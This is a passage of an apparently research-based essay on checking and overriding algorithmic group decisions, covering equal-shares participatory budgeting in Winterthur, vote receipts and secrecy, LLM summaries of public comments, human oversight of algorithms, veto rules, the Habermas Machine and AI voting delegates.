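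However, these members would probably have trusted a faulty program just as much, like the people who trusted the staged display in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues. Misunderstanding also affects the votes. A member who thinks the highest score wins may give her points to the wrong projects, and the program will then correctly apply a vote that does not reflect what she wanted.

A member who trusts a method she doesn't understand seems to have no control over it herself, but her committee may still have control through others. This requires some members to understand the count, have time to check it, and be able to get a mistake corrected, just as a treasurer's accounts are trustworthy largely because somebody else audits them.

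### Rules that citizens cannot recompute

A stricter view is that a group should not use a rule if its members can't redo the calculation. The greedy rule passes this test but equal shares does not, since Boehmer considers it exceedingly hard to carry out by hand in a real vote. The strict view is easy to apply and removes the need to trust any programmer. It also protects voters before the vote, when they have to decide what to support and there are no receipts yet.

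Boehmer replies that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A good explanation should work as a "verification code" that lets people test a decision without knowing how the program reached it. Insisting on simple rules also has a drawback. In the example, voters 7 to 10 get nothing under the greedy rule.

The best-known legal statement on this is a German judgment about voting machines. On 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on complaints about computers made by Nedap, which some constituencies had used in the 2005 parliamentary election. The machines stored votes only electronically. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a machine's storage medium in under five minutes.

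The Federal Constitutional Court held that every citizen must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge", according to its press release *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). An on-screen message confirming the vote or a printout of the totals is not enough. Official testing of the machines and publication of the source code cannot make up for the missing check, because only specialists can judge them. An independent paper record can make the check possible, for example a slip that the voter inspects before it goes into a box for a possible recount. The court let the election result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had failed or been tampered with.

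The judgment concerns parliamentary elections and does not bind a foundation's grant committee, but its standard is useful. It supports Boehmer's point that open code is no substitute for checks by ordinary people. But it also favours the strict view, because the court wanted citizens to be able to check the steps from casting the vote to working out the result, whereas Boehmer wants to move attention from the process to the outcome. Since B and C would also pass the priceability test, receipts alone would probably not satisfy the court.

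A small committee can get closer to the court's standard by checking the steps of equal shares one at a time. For each round, the program prints every voter's remaining money, the winner and each project's effective vote count. Members use a calculator to confirm that the winner had the highest count. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* notes that a project's effective vote count is never higher than its number of votes, so members can skip any project with fewer votes than the winner's effective count. The rule funds one project per round, so in Winterthur in 2024 each of the six discussion groups would have had about three rounds to check. With thousands of voters this is impractical, and residents have to rely on independent people who rerun the count.

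### Summaries by language models

Organisers who use a language model to summarise comments can link the summary to its sources, publish the prompts and settings, and run the model more than once. They cannot give participants a receipt, because summarising involves no payments.

*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents VoicesView, a tool for council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. A resident types in an issue, the tool finds ten relevant public comments, and a language model summarises them. Each statement in the summary links to the comment behind it and to the video of the speaker, so anyone can check the summary against what people actually said.

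Links do not show what a summary leaves out. Seattle's collection holds 1,292 comments, and a summary covers only the ten that the search picked. Such a tool may also reassure users more than it should. Among the 72 residents who tried it, the share who felt that local government heard them rose from 28 to 46 percent, although they had only read other people's comments and the council had done nothing new.

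*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identified topics in 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation on consumer protection online. For every topic it found in a response, the model had to copy out a supporting passage word for word. The researchers compared the 20,951 quotations with the originals, and 99.1 percent matched. A match shows that the passage is in the response, but the model may still have put it under the wrong topic, and the researchers have yet to test this systematically.

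Their tool also displays the model's name, its settings and the time of each run, and lets users switch between runs. It lists the paragraphs that were not given to the model, so readers can look for omissions there. Bertaglia and colleagues advise organisers to save the output of every stage and each version of the prompt, because choices such as which paragraphs to skip affect the model's output.

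Repeat runs matter because a model can give a different answer to the same question. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked models several times for the main themes in the same customer feedback. They measured the change between two runs as

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with one in common have a churn of 0.8. With 1,000 records, the model Claude Opus 4.8 had an average churn of 0.765, so most themes changed from one run to the next. With a system that sorted the records into fixed categories beforehand, churn fell to 0.104.

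Bagal and colleagues tested their own system on customer feedback, and they stress that a stable answer can still be wrong. Fixed categories can also hide what people wanted to say. In the European consultation, about 11 percent of the topics, including age verification and the power of payment companies to block purchases, fell outside the seven categories that the researchers had set in advance. An organiser can use a fixed list with room for new themes, run the model ten times, and publish how often each new theme appeared. If a theme appears in three of the ten runs, a person needs to read the comments.

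Omissions remain the hardest problem, and they affect some participants more than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models in which the summaries were less representative of people who thought their opinion was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for one about AI. Newer models may do better. Asking a second chatbot to check the summary is a weak safeguard, because the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings in that study never exceeded 0.4.

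Personal experience may be especially easy to lose in a summary. *DOCKET* (2026) found that 60 percent of the claims in comments models wrote on proposed US regulations were about procedure, compared with 16 percent in people's comments, and that claims from experience almost disappeared. The models were writing comments, not summarising them, but an organiser could check summaries for the same loss.

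The closest equivalent to a receipt would give each participant her own comment back with the summary sentences that draw on it, or a note that none do. VoicesView's links run in the opposite direction. Where that is too much work, the organiser can draw 30 comments at random and have people check whether the summary covers each one. If it covers all 30, the share of comments it leaves out is probably below 10 percent. If it covers all of a sample of about 60, the share is probably below 5 percent.

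### Receipts and the secret ballot

A receipt reveals how somebody voted. The German court saw no conflict between secrecy and public checking, because voters mark their papers in private and everything after that can happen in public. This works when thousands of people put one or two crosses on identical papers, since many of the marked papers look the same. A ballot with yes-or-no answers on 56 projects is likely to be unique, so it could identify the voter.

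If the Winterthur organisers had published the 37 ballots of 2024 without names, someone who knew five projects that a colleague supported could probably have identified her ballot and read her other 51 answers. The chance would have been about 86 percent if each project had the support of about a third of the members and members chose independently of each other. Deleting the names therefore offers little protection in a small group, although anyone recounting the votes would need exactly this file.

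Comments can also reveal who made them. Yan and colleagues anonymise the speakers, but users can still click through to the video. In an assembly of 40 people, a word-for-word quotation may be enough to identify the speaker.

Yang and Scheurer acknowledge that voting privacy limits how much a committee can publish, and *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper by researchers on digital democracy, calls for records that are traceable and still respect privacy. In a small committee, the organiser can divide the information:

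- Each member sees her own receipt in private.
- Everyone sees, for each winner, its cost and number of supporters, and for each loser, how much money its supporters had left.
- Two or three people whom the committee has chosen see all the ballots, rerun the count and promise confidentiality.

Members then have to trust the checkers, but they can pick people with no tie to the organiser. The public totals can still reveal some votes. If every member supported a project, for example, anyone who sees its total can tell how each member voted on it.

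A receipt also lets a member prove how she voted. In a city like Winterthur, members may know the artists who apply for money, and an applicant could ask a friend on the committee to show her receipt. Organisers can reduce this risk by showing receipts on a screen at the meeting without handing out copies, though anyone with a phone can still take a picture.

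## Letting the group change or reject the result

A member who learns from a receipt that something went wrong also needs a way to get the result changed. Members of the 2024 Winterthur committee could propose changes. After the method of equal shares had picked 18 projects for CHF 190,000, the organisers divided the members at random into small groups and let them propose vetoes and smaller grants.

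No group vetoed a project, but the members proposed halving the grant for "Kultur-Agenda", an online calendar of cultural events, from CHF 18,000 to CHF 9,000.

### Approval or rubber stamp

Yang and Bachmann take the absence of vetoes as a sign that the members approved of the list. That is plausible, because the list came from the members' own votes a few weeks earlier and they had already seen it on the display. The cut also suggests that they didn't simply rubber-stamp the list, since somebody must have read the calendar's application closely enough to think that half the money would be enough.

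But a committee that approved the list without scrutiny could have left almost the same record. Questioning an amount is easier than vetoing a project, which requires a member to tell colleagues who voted for it that it doesn't deserve the money. The members also had another CHF 190,000 to discuss that day, so they had little reason to spend time on projects that looked settled. And with only 18 projects, a committee inclined to veto one in ten would still veto none about 15 percent of the time.

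An organiser who wants to know which it was can collect better evidence:

- Before the groups talk, each member privately marks the projects she would remove. If several members mark the same project and the groups still veto nothing, the discussion has suppressed objections.
- The organiser mixes a few projects that narrowly lost into the list, without labels, and asks the groups which ones they would fund. If they accept the losers as readily as the winners, their approval says little about the rule.
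- In a practice round, the organiser plants mistakes, such as a grant with an extra zero, and tells members that there are some but not where. Blank forms in the real round mean much more from a committee that found the planted mistakes.

### How a veto can undo a fair result

Suppose the group in the ten-voter example can veto a project by simple majority. Equal shares has funded A, which voters 1 to 6 support, and C, which voters 7 to 10 support, leaving 10 of the 100 unspent. Voters 1 to 6 veto C. That frees 30, which together with the unspent 10 is exactly enough for B, the most popular project left. The group ends up with A and B, as it would have under the greedy rule, and voters 7 to 10 get no project they support.

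Nobody has tampered with the count or broken a rule. Five of the six who voted for the veto gain a second project. Voter 6 supports only A and gains nothing, so the project of the four who didn't vote for the veto depends on whether she goes along with her neighbours.

A cut can do the same thing on a smaller scale. If the majority halves C's grant to 15, there is 25 to spend, which pays for D, a project only voters 1 to 4 support. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that reductions may compromise the proportionality that equal shares is meant to ensure. They suggest adjusting the amounts before the count, though they think this might ask too much of the members. If Kultur-Agenda had asked for CHF 9,000 from the start, its supporters would have paid half as much and had CHF 9,000 more between them for other projects. When the cut comes after the count, that money is no longer theirs to allocate.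 In 2025 the committee could reduce a request by at most 20 percent, according to Yang and Scheurer, which limits how much money a cut can move.

What a veto does to the minority depends mostly on where the money goes next.

| After the majority vetoes C | Funded | Unspent |
|---|---|---|
| The group funds the most popular project that fits | A and B | 0 |
| The organisers rerun the rule without C, then raise all the virtual accounts until nothing more fits | A and D | 25 |
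| The organisers rerun the rule without C and stop there | A | 40 |
| Voters 7 to 10 get their payments back, and the money is reserved for projects they support | A | 40 |

Returning the money to those who paid is the best of these remedies in my example, and probably in general, because it removes the motive to veto a project for its money. Voters 1 to 5 can no longer gain B by vetoing C. They can still veto C because they dislike it, but then voters 7 to 10 keep their 40 and can spend it on a cheaper version of C or carry it into the next round. The 40 must be reserved for them, because the usual ways of using up leftover money would otherwise pass it to the majority's projects, as the first two rows show.

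Rerunning the rule looks more neutral because it treats everybody alike, but it can replace projects that nobody objected to. A project sometimes wins only because its rival's supporters have already spent their money. Once the veto gives them that money back, the rerun may fund the rival instead.

Requiring a supermajority for a veto protects only large minorities. If a veto needs seven votes out of ten, voters 1 to 6 can't pass it alone. But with 35 members present, as in Winterthur, a two-thirds rule requires 24 votes, so it takes 12 members to block a veto. Equal shares protects much smaller groups. With CHF 190,000 and 37 voters, three members who haven't spent any of their shares can pay for a project costing CHF 15,000, but the other members could still veto it under a two-thirds rule. An organiser can add a second condition that at least half of the project's own supporters must agree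 to drop it. They probably would if the venue had closed or the project's budget turned out to be invented. The condition works less well when the supporters are friends of the artist.

Having to record a reason makes a selfish veto more embarrassing, though it can't prevent one. The committee can agree on acceptable grounds in advance, such as false information in the application or a project that cannot take place. Too few votes should not be one of them, because the rule exists to fund some projects that most people did not vote for. Reasons also help applicants. One applicant interviewed for Stauffiger's report said that pitching a project to a lay committee in a few words was a bit like "fishing in the dark".

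### Why human oversight often fails

Research on public officials points to another problem, which is that people who can override an algorithm sometimes do so badly or not at all. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that require or recommend human checks on public-sector algorithms. These policies fall into three groups.

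| What the documents ask for | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Adding a token human is enough to escape the rule |
| A person with discretion to override | 14 | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | None of them defines it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or help little |

*Better together* explains that the EU's AI Act also relies on overseers, who must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a high-risk system's output.

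Green first argues that people can't perform the checks these policies assign to them. People tend to defer to machines, which psychologists call "automation bias". They miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice although the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also err in the other direction. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

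Explanations don't reliably help either. In some experiments that Green cites, they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is mistaken, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

The second argument is that a human check reassures the public that a doubtful system is safe to use, and the person doing the checking takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had put the system's error rate at 96 percent, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green argues that the people who chose to buy and use such a system should answer for it, and that better checking by detectives would not have made it a good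 choice.

Green would still let governments use algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. It would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable, considering how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has done in tests. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that this oversight works, by testing it first with laypeople, then with the staff who will do the job, and by monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments there may not use such technology until the council has discussed their report in public and approved its use.

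This procedure would be burdensome for a foundation that gives away CHF 380,000 a year, and Green intends it for high-stakes uses. But its central demand is easy to meet on a smaller scale. An organiser who tells residents that "the committee can always veto the result" is making a claim about how committees behave, and can test that claim in a practice round before relying on it.

Green also gives a counterexample. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors. So oversight can work, but it is unclear under what conditions.

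### Newer evidence on following advice

More recent experiments support the first argument. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received fair recommendations and others biased ones. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which presents the same study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

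These professionals went against the AI almost half the time, but they were just as likely to reject good advice as bad. An organiser therefore can't judge a veto round by the number of vetoes. A better test is to plant mistakes in the results and check whether the group vetoes those more often than sound results.

Practice may not fix the problem. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also lists successes, including the many users who easily spot chatbots' factual errors. Those users may do better partly because they know something about the subject from other sources. Members of a local committee often have such knowledge too, for example that a venue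 closed last year or that a festival already has a sponsor.

People affected by algorithmic decisions still value a human who can step in. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, then ran an experiment in which 223 participants read about a city searching for illegal holiday rentals. The city used either a fully automated system or one in which a human took part in the decision. Participants rated the system with a human as more capable and more benevolent. Their ratings showed no clear difference between systems that followed fixed rules and those that estimated probabilities, or between systems that did and did not use public data.

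The respondents judged an arrangement from a description, so their ratings show that a human check is popular but not whether it catches mistakes. Two earlier experiments that compared the same kinds of arrangement found no clear difference in perceived fairness. The human in Yurrita and colleagues' study was also an official, and the people affected by the decision could not intervene themselves, unlike the Winterthur members.

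### From one official to a whole group

Green's argument applies only partly to a committee, because a committee has more people who might notice a mistake. If each of 35 members independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent. For a group of six it is only 47 percent. An organiser who divides the list of projects among the small groups to save time therefore loses much of this advantage, so it is better to let every group look at every project.

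But members who study the same screen and talk as they go do not check the list independently. If the first speaker says it seems fine, the others have less reason to read it. Green considers it promising to ask officials for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and this method also suits a committee well. Each member can note which projects she would fund, or at least which ones worry her, before the list appears. The Winterthur members had done something similar when they voted online.

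The blame problem remains largely the same. If a funded project collapses, the organisers can say that the committee could have objected, even though the organisers chose the rule, the time allowed for review and its form. A committee given 20 minutes to review 18 grants has not really taken over responsibility for the result.

The idea of a correct answer does not carry over from a judge's risk score to a list of cultural grants. The risk score is a forecast that later events can contradict, whereas the list can be wrong in two ways. The program may have misapplied the rule, for example because someone typed a vote into the wrong row. A recount will find the right answer in that case, so it would make no sense to put the mistake to a vote. Or the program may have applied the rule correctly and produced a list that members dislike. Disagreement about a project is a matter of judgement, and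 the members' judgement is at least as good a guide as the rule.

Members can also gain from their overrides, which officials are not supposed to do. Voters 1 to 5, for example, get a project out of theirs. Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) argue in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* that a contested algorithm affects several publics with competing interests. They would have these publics deliberate about the algorithm and bring the conflicts into the open before anyone looks for a majority. Their example is a program that predicts reoffending, where officials may care most about overall accuracy and defendants about false alarms. Deliberation may not end in agreement.

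For a budget, this means asking who would lose from a veto before asking who is in favour. The display could list a project's cost next to the number of its supporters who have no other funded project. In the example, the line for C would read "four of four", so the majority would at least know that a veto would leave all four of C's supporters without a funded project.

### Changing a text

Many groups have to agree on words instead of a list, and a veto is a crude tool for that. Members usually want to change a sentence. The best-known attempt to build this into an algorithm is the Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It mediates between people who do not talk to each other directly. Tessler and colleagues describe how it worked in the experiments published in 2024, with groups of up to five:

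1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings.
4. The members rank the drafts that come out of it, and the group's top choice becomes the first statement.
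5. Each member writes a criticism of that statement.
6. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

A round took about 15 minutes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of such tools, reports 5,734 participants, all from the UK. More than 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Statements revised in response to the criticisms won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in. The groups were also less divided at the end than at the beginning.

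The effect on minorities is less clear. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its share, possibly because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Yet *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also reports that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. Both can be true if the text moved towards the minority while people's opinions moved towards the majority. A dissenter might then see her objection in the final statement but have fewer allies than before.

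The experiments used Chinchilla, which later models have long surpassed, so they show more about what a procedure of drafting and criticism can do than about what today's systems would write. One finding about the design may stay relevant longer. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

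That election also limits members' control because it discards most of the drafts, based on predicted preferences, before anyone has read them. If the model mispredicts a member's preferences, perhaps because she writes in non-standard English, drafts she would have liked may be discarded without her ever knowing. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them during the process, and having the system ask questions when it is unsure about someone. The procedure they describe also ends with a choice between two statements and has no step at which the group can reject both.

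In larger groups, it is harder to check whether a revision is faithful to the criticisms. A thousand criticisms of 100 words each come to 100,000 words, and no participant will read them all. Tessler and colleagues propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then one for all ten clusters, and people could inspect the statements at every level. They have not yet tested this on real groups of that size. *Habermolt* (2026) points to another limit, which is that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An organiser who plans four rounds of criticism may find that only the most determined members are left to shape the final text for everyone.

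*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 24 groups in South Korea, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role, worked on two business decisions. Some groups had no AI, and in others an AI posted its own counterarguments. In the rest, the junior member could privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them, mixed them with its own arguments and posted them so that nobody could tell who had written what.

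The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The disguised messages got the junior members to participate more, but made them feel less satisfied and less safe. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. The experiment had only about eight groups per arrangement, and its hierarchy was steeper than in most citizens' panels. Even so, an organiser who wants shy members to object would do better to collect objections on paper and read them out word for word than to pass them through a chatbot.

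Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's point that Habermas himself does not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of deliberative democracy built into the machine, including what it optimises, what data it learned from and how it combines rankings. A critique in Communications of the ACM adds that friction between people helps them understand each other's values, and that participants who deal only with a machine miss this friction.

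Tessler and colleagues concede that their procedure lacks the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet, although it spares participants the pressure to say what others want to hear. The criticism is strongest when the machine replaces the discussion, and much weaker when a panel has already argued for two days and wants a first draft by the evening. In that case a human facilitator can edit the draft, as Tessler and colleagues also suggest, and the panel can amend it sentence by sentence.

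Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for agreement in large groups could also produce short, bland statements, which would be of little use to anyone who has to act on them. A panel can guard against this by allowing a minority to publish its own statement beside the main one. The majority then has less need to weaken the text to win everyone's support, and the minority can stay on the panel without signing it.

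### What an override rule has to settle

A committee needs different ways to handle mistakes, disputed projects and disputed texts. The table gives a starting point for a committee of about 35 members.

| | Mistake in the count | Disputed project | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | Any member | Any four members, in private | Any member, in writing |
| When | Until the organisers announce the grants | In one fixed round, after members have noted their concerns alone | After each draft, for a number of rounds agreed beforehand |
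| Majority needed | None, because a recount settles it | Two thirds of those present and half of the project's supporters | Two thirds for the final text |
| What happens next | The organisers correct the data and run the count again | The money goes back to the members who paid | A facilitator redrafts, and any minority may add a statement |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. If a single member can force a debate about any project, a committee with 18 projects may spend the afternoon on vetoes. If ten members are needed, someone who knows something damaging about a project has to campaign against it first. Supporters should vote through the voting tool, which already has a record of who they are, because a show of hands would reveal their ballots.

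The limit of one round for projects is meant to stop members from vetoing until they get the list they want. It also protects applicants, who should not be told they have a grant and then lose it days later. Some projects will still fail later, as three of the 17 in Aarau did. The committee can decide in advance that the money for failed projects stays in the supporters' accounts if the same members meet again, and otherwise goes into the next year's budget.

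Finally, somebody has to record who proposed each override (as a number, without names), the reason, the votes for and against, and where the money went. After three or four committees, the organisers could check whether vetoed projects had more problems than those that passed, and whether the money usually went to the majority.

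## Letting individuals decline AI tools or have an AI vote for them

The group decides whether to override the algorithm, so an outvoted member has to accept the result. She can't opt out of the counting rule either, because a budget has one list of winners, which applies to her whether or not she trusts the program behind it. Not voting also affects the count. In the ten-voter example, if voter 7 doesn't vote, the other nine start with 11.11 each instead of 10.

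A chatbot, an AI summary or an AI delegate handles one person's question, words or vote, so an organiser can switch it off for her and leave it on for everyone else. The Winterthur program that formed the discussion groups combined the members' votes to draw its map, but an organiser could still leave out a member who objects and assign her to a group by lot.

### What a refusal needs

If refusing costs time or influence, only the most determined people will do it. The cost differs from tool to tool.

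| Tool | Human route | How a refuser could lose influence | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions | A phone line or desk with the same information | Her answer comes after the deadline for proposals | The organiser publishes how many people used the chatbot |
| AI summary of comments | A person reads her comment and adds it to the same summary | Her comment ends up in an appendix that nobody reads | The recording stops whenever she speaks |
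| AI delegate | She votes herself, by the same deadline | Delegates vote every time, and she sometimes can't | The published results separate the two kinds of vote |

Summaries are the hardest case. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on a park and 50 refuse the AI. The model counts 120 people who want more benches, and a member of staff finds eight more among the 50. The summary should then give a single total of 128. The human route can also give refusers too much weight, because a careful reader may get more out of 50 comments than a model gets out of 950. The organiser can check whether refusers' comments count for too little or too much by running the spot check on randomly drawn comments from each route separately.

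A member who asks for the recording to stop during a meeting reveals her objection to the whole table. It is better to collect objections in writing beforehand and give every table a human note-taker if anyone has objected. This needs planning, because the forecasting experiments suggest a sizeable minority may object.

Usage statistics can also expose people who decline an AI tool. If an organiser announces that 36 of 37 members used the chatbot, the others will wonder who didn't. Exact figures about people who vote on behalf of others could similarly help someone buy or force votes. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) suggests publishing such figures only above a threshold, or adding random noise to them. A small committee could reasonably publish usage only if at least five members used the tool and at least five did not.

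People who decline an AI delegate can have less influence than those who use one, even when every vote counts the same. If a city holds ten votes a year, a delegate can take part in all ten, while a busy resident who votes for herself may vote in only six. An organiser can reduce the gap by holding fewer votes and keeping each one open for longer.

### How an AI delegate works

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents discuss questions on behalf of their users and settle on a joint statement. *Habermolt*, a technical report from May 2026, describes the process:

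1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views in a text file, its memory.
2. The user sets how often the agent looks for new discussions. It joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient, without asking her.
3. The agent writes a short opinion in her name, based on the notes.
4. The agent ranks the joint statements that other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. A voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the statement that beats every rival one against one. If no statement does, it compares how strong the victories were.
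5. The user can read everything on a review page, where she can edit an opinion, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it. A weekly email shows her the action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

Users can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before the agent writes anything. Discussions have no fixed end, and each change leads to a new count.

The interview affects the result before any vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), an account of the project by its builders, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, gives the example of banning social media for under-15s. A parent leans towards a ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also chooses what to write down and how to interpret a vague answer.

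On Habermolt, an opinion stands until its user changes or withdraws it. When Low, Duys and their colleagues wrote their report, the site had 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 users whose opinions came from an agent on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. A correction usually updates the agent's notes, so it affects later opinions, but the agent's earlier opinions in similar discussions stay unchanged. The more active the agent has been, the more old opinions its user has to find and correct by hand.

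Most of the other 83 users probably never looked at what their agents wrote, because nothing depended on the outcome. Low and Duys also make this point, and people might check more often if real money were at stake. It's still possible that the 83 users were content with what their agents wrote.

Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks questions and writes a summary. The party receives the summary only if the citizen confirms it, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation’* (2026), a report on a workshop in Seoul. On Habermolt, a user's agent keeps speaking for her even if she does nothing. Team Mirai's arrangement is much safer for a binding vote, although it can't represent people who never respond.

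### How closely delegates match people

The opinions on Habermolt give some reason for doubt. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. Still, if agents' opinions resemble each other more than their users' opinions do, some of what the agents write comes from the model.

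The joint statements also scored low on how easily a policymaker could act on them. Two language models gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Statements from a single model that the researchers had told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but they fitted the agents' profiles less well. Language models judged that fit too, so the scores don't show whether the users themselves would have agreed with the statements.

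*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero from October 2026, tests how well a model can predict a person's choices. In augmented democracy, each citizen could train a software agent to express her preferences on many separate proposals, so she would no longer have to accept one party's whole programme. The data come from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro.

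Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political views. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time and the next three 69 to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were also more accurate than a simple rule that assumes left-wing voters choose Lula's proposals and conservatives choose Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something beyond party loyalty.

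But an agent that is right 76.7 percent of the time would get ten choices in a row right only about 7 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. All six models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without, so a city that gave everyone such a delegate would represent some groups less accurately than others. Some models changed their answer in more than 30 percent of cases when the two proposals swapped places. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such a system. The models in this part of the thesis date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones that have interviewed their users may well do better, but the thesis does not test that.

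Predictions for a whole group were more accurate. A random 5 percent of the 267 participants, about 13 people, poorly represented how popular each proposal was with the full group (R² of about 30 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect match). Adding the model's predictions for other participants raised R² to about 75 percent.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found the same contrast in the participatory budgeting vote in Aarau. The researchers gave language models descriptions of real voters, had them fill in ballots, and compared these with the voters' own ballots, project against project. The ballots matched in 5.7 percent of these comparisons for the actual vote and 28 percent for a survey beforehand. The match was 84.5 percent in US presidential elections, where the model chooses between only two candidates. But when the researchers counted the Aarau ballots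 with equal shares or another proportional rule, the winners matched those from the human ballots by about 70 percent. The greedy rule did much worse, even after the researchers adjusted for it funding fewer projects.

Delegates can misrepresent their users and still produce a similar list of winners. If one delegate wrongly supports the playground and another wrongly drops it, its vote total is still right, but two people have been misrepresented. Under equal shares, their virtual money has also gone to projects they did not choose.

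Majumdar and colleagues also found that AI stand-ins worked better for people who were likely to abstain than for voters in general. This is the best evidence for using delegates for absent people, but the likely abstainers in this study had all voted. The researchers identified them from survey answers that suggested low digital skills, little political engagement or distrust of institutions. The models also relied on their answers about the kinds of project they liked, and did much worse without those answers. Residents who don't vote have usually not filled in a survey, so an organiser would have to reach them before a delegate could represent them.

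### Earlier ways of handing over a vote

Under liquid democracy, each voter can cast her own vote or hand it to someone she trusts, and she can take it back. Ford describes a version in which she can choose different delegates for different topics, such as a doctor for health and a shopkeeper for the local economy, and they can pass the votes on to specialists. An AI delegate could work the same way, with the voter giving it separate permission for each topic, such as parks or schools.

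Liquid democracy can also concentrate voting power in a few people. When the German Pirate Party tried it internally, one professor gained a great deal of it. Ford calls such people "accidental dictators" and suggests rewarding voters who split their vote. A voter who chose two delegates would give each 71 percent of a vote, or 141 percent in total, and one who chose four would give each half a vote, or two votes in total. This may work between delegates, but on a yes-or-no question it would be unfair to people who vote directly. They would have one vote each, while a neighbour whose four delegates all agree would have two.

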